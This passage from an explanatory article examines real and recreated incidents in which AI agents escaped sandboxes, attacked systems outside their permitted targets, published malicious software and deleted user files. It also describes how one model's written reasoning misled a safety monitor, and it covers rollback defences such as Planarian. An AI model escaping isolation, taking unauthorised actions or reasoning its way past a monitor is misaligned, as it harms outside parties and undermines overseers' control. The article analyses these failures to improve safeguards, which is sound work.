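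Capability played a different role in the Hugging Face case, where isolation was in place. OpenAI's models got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which a weaker agent might not have managed. In September, another OpenAI model got around its isolation during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

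The Claude models needed less technical skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes their techniques as basic. But the models persisted for 10 to 34 hours per run, and Mythos 5 tried several ways to open an account before it could publish its software. A less capable model with the same open connection might have given up.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The model could reach outside systems without escaping, so their safety depended on it leaving them alone.

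How the models handled evidence about their surroundings is harder to assess. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September after more experiments. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had received during the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In another, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

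Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had also been reckless. By contrast, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model decided to stop, but this may have been luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays from that point.

These experiments suggest that a split can also fail when the agent misclassifies what it encounters. A rule against harming real companies gives little protection if the agent classifies each company as fake. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about half when the researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results.

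### Recreated incidents and missing denominators

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents. In one, an agent can complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, an agent can't finish a coding task without testing or breaking the limits of its *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took a severely harmful action in the first simulation, and the share in which it tried to escape in the second.

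| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5 but did far less harm, so the results don't support a simple rule that more capable models are more dangerous. Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic considered training Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure, but left them out, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised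 actions.

The percentages are less informative than the comparison, because another AI system ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only when they treated the situation in their reasoning as in some way fake, which in this case it was.

How common such behaviour appears also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched more widely, through roughly 481 million records, and found no other cases as serious. That makes seven runs in total, or about one per 69 million records. In the recreated exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. Most of the records in the wider search probably didn't involve both an open connection and a task the agent couldn't otherwise complete. Anthropic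 doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, so none of these figures is a rate for deployed agents.

User reports, like the historical cases, usually don't record how often nothing went wrong, so they show how failures happen but not how common they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Writing to files, including overwriting them, accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, there was harm outside the agent's project.

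Vaughan's collection of GPT-5.6 reports has the same limitation. In every case the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox. This fits the idea that sandboxes prevent such losses, and there is good reason to believe they do, since a sandbox can block changes to files outside the project. But the pattern would be weaker evidence if most people who gave the agent large cleanup jobs also turned the sandbox off.

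Controlled tests have a known number of trials, so they can measure failure rates, but they cover only what their designers thought to check. OpenAI's tests detected GPT-5.6's tendency to exceed its instructions before users started losing files, but Anthropic's tests did not show how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic's researchers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. They have since added one, but it covers only that combination.

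### Snapshots and rollback

Unlike a broken vase, a deleted file can often be restored exactly. Engineers can therefore make some digital components resilient by saving a copy of their state, called a *snapshot*, before an agent acts. If something goes wrong, they can restore that state with a *rollback*.

Restoring an earlier state is straightforward for files on one machine, but many agents also change databases and other services elsewhere. Suppose an agent cleans up a customer database and saves a report of its changes on the user's computer. If the user restores only the computer, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain.

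*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can undo an agent's changes both inside its sandbox and in outside services. It saves the sandbox's files and running programs. For outside services, it passes the agent's requests through another program that records how to reverse each one. If the agent asks to delete three rows from a database, for example, the program first copies the rows so that a rollback can restore them. A rollback reverses the latest changes first, in case they depend on earlier ones. In tests on system and database administration, the system added 1% to 3% to the time the agent took.

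The protection covers only the state that the system captures. Guo and colleagues built the outside part for databases and assume that nobody else is changing the same data. If an agent alters a customer's address and a colleague then corrects the phone number in the same row, restoring the saved row would erase the correction. The snapshots also have to stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete them can remove the protection.

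Rollback also depends on someone noticing the damage. It could recover the file that the agent emptied in the merging task, but the merged file looks right, so the user might not check the emptied one for weeks. By then, returning to the old snapshot would also discard weeks of legitimate work, unless the user could restore that file alone.

Some effects can't be reversed by restoring data. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, but anyone who used it will still know what they read. The public repository removed Mythos 5's malicious software in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Planarian refuses any request to an outside service if it can't reverse the request. Applied strictly, that rule would stop an agent from sending any email, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it said.
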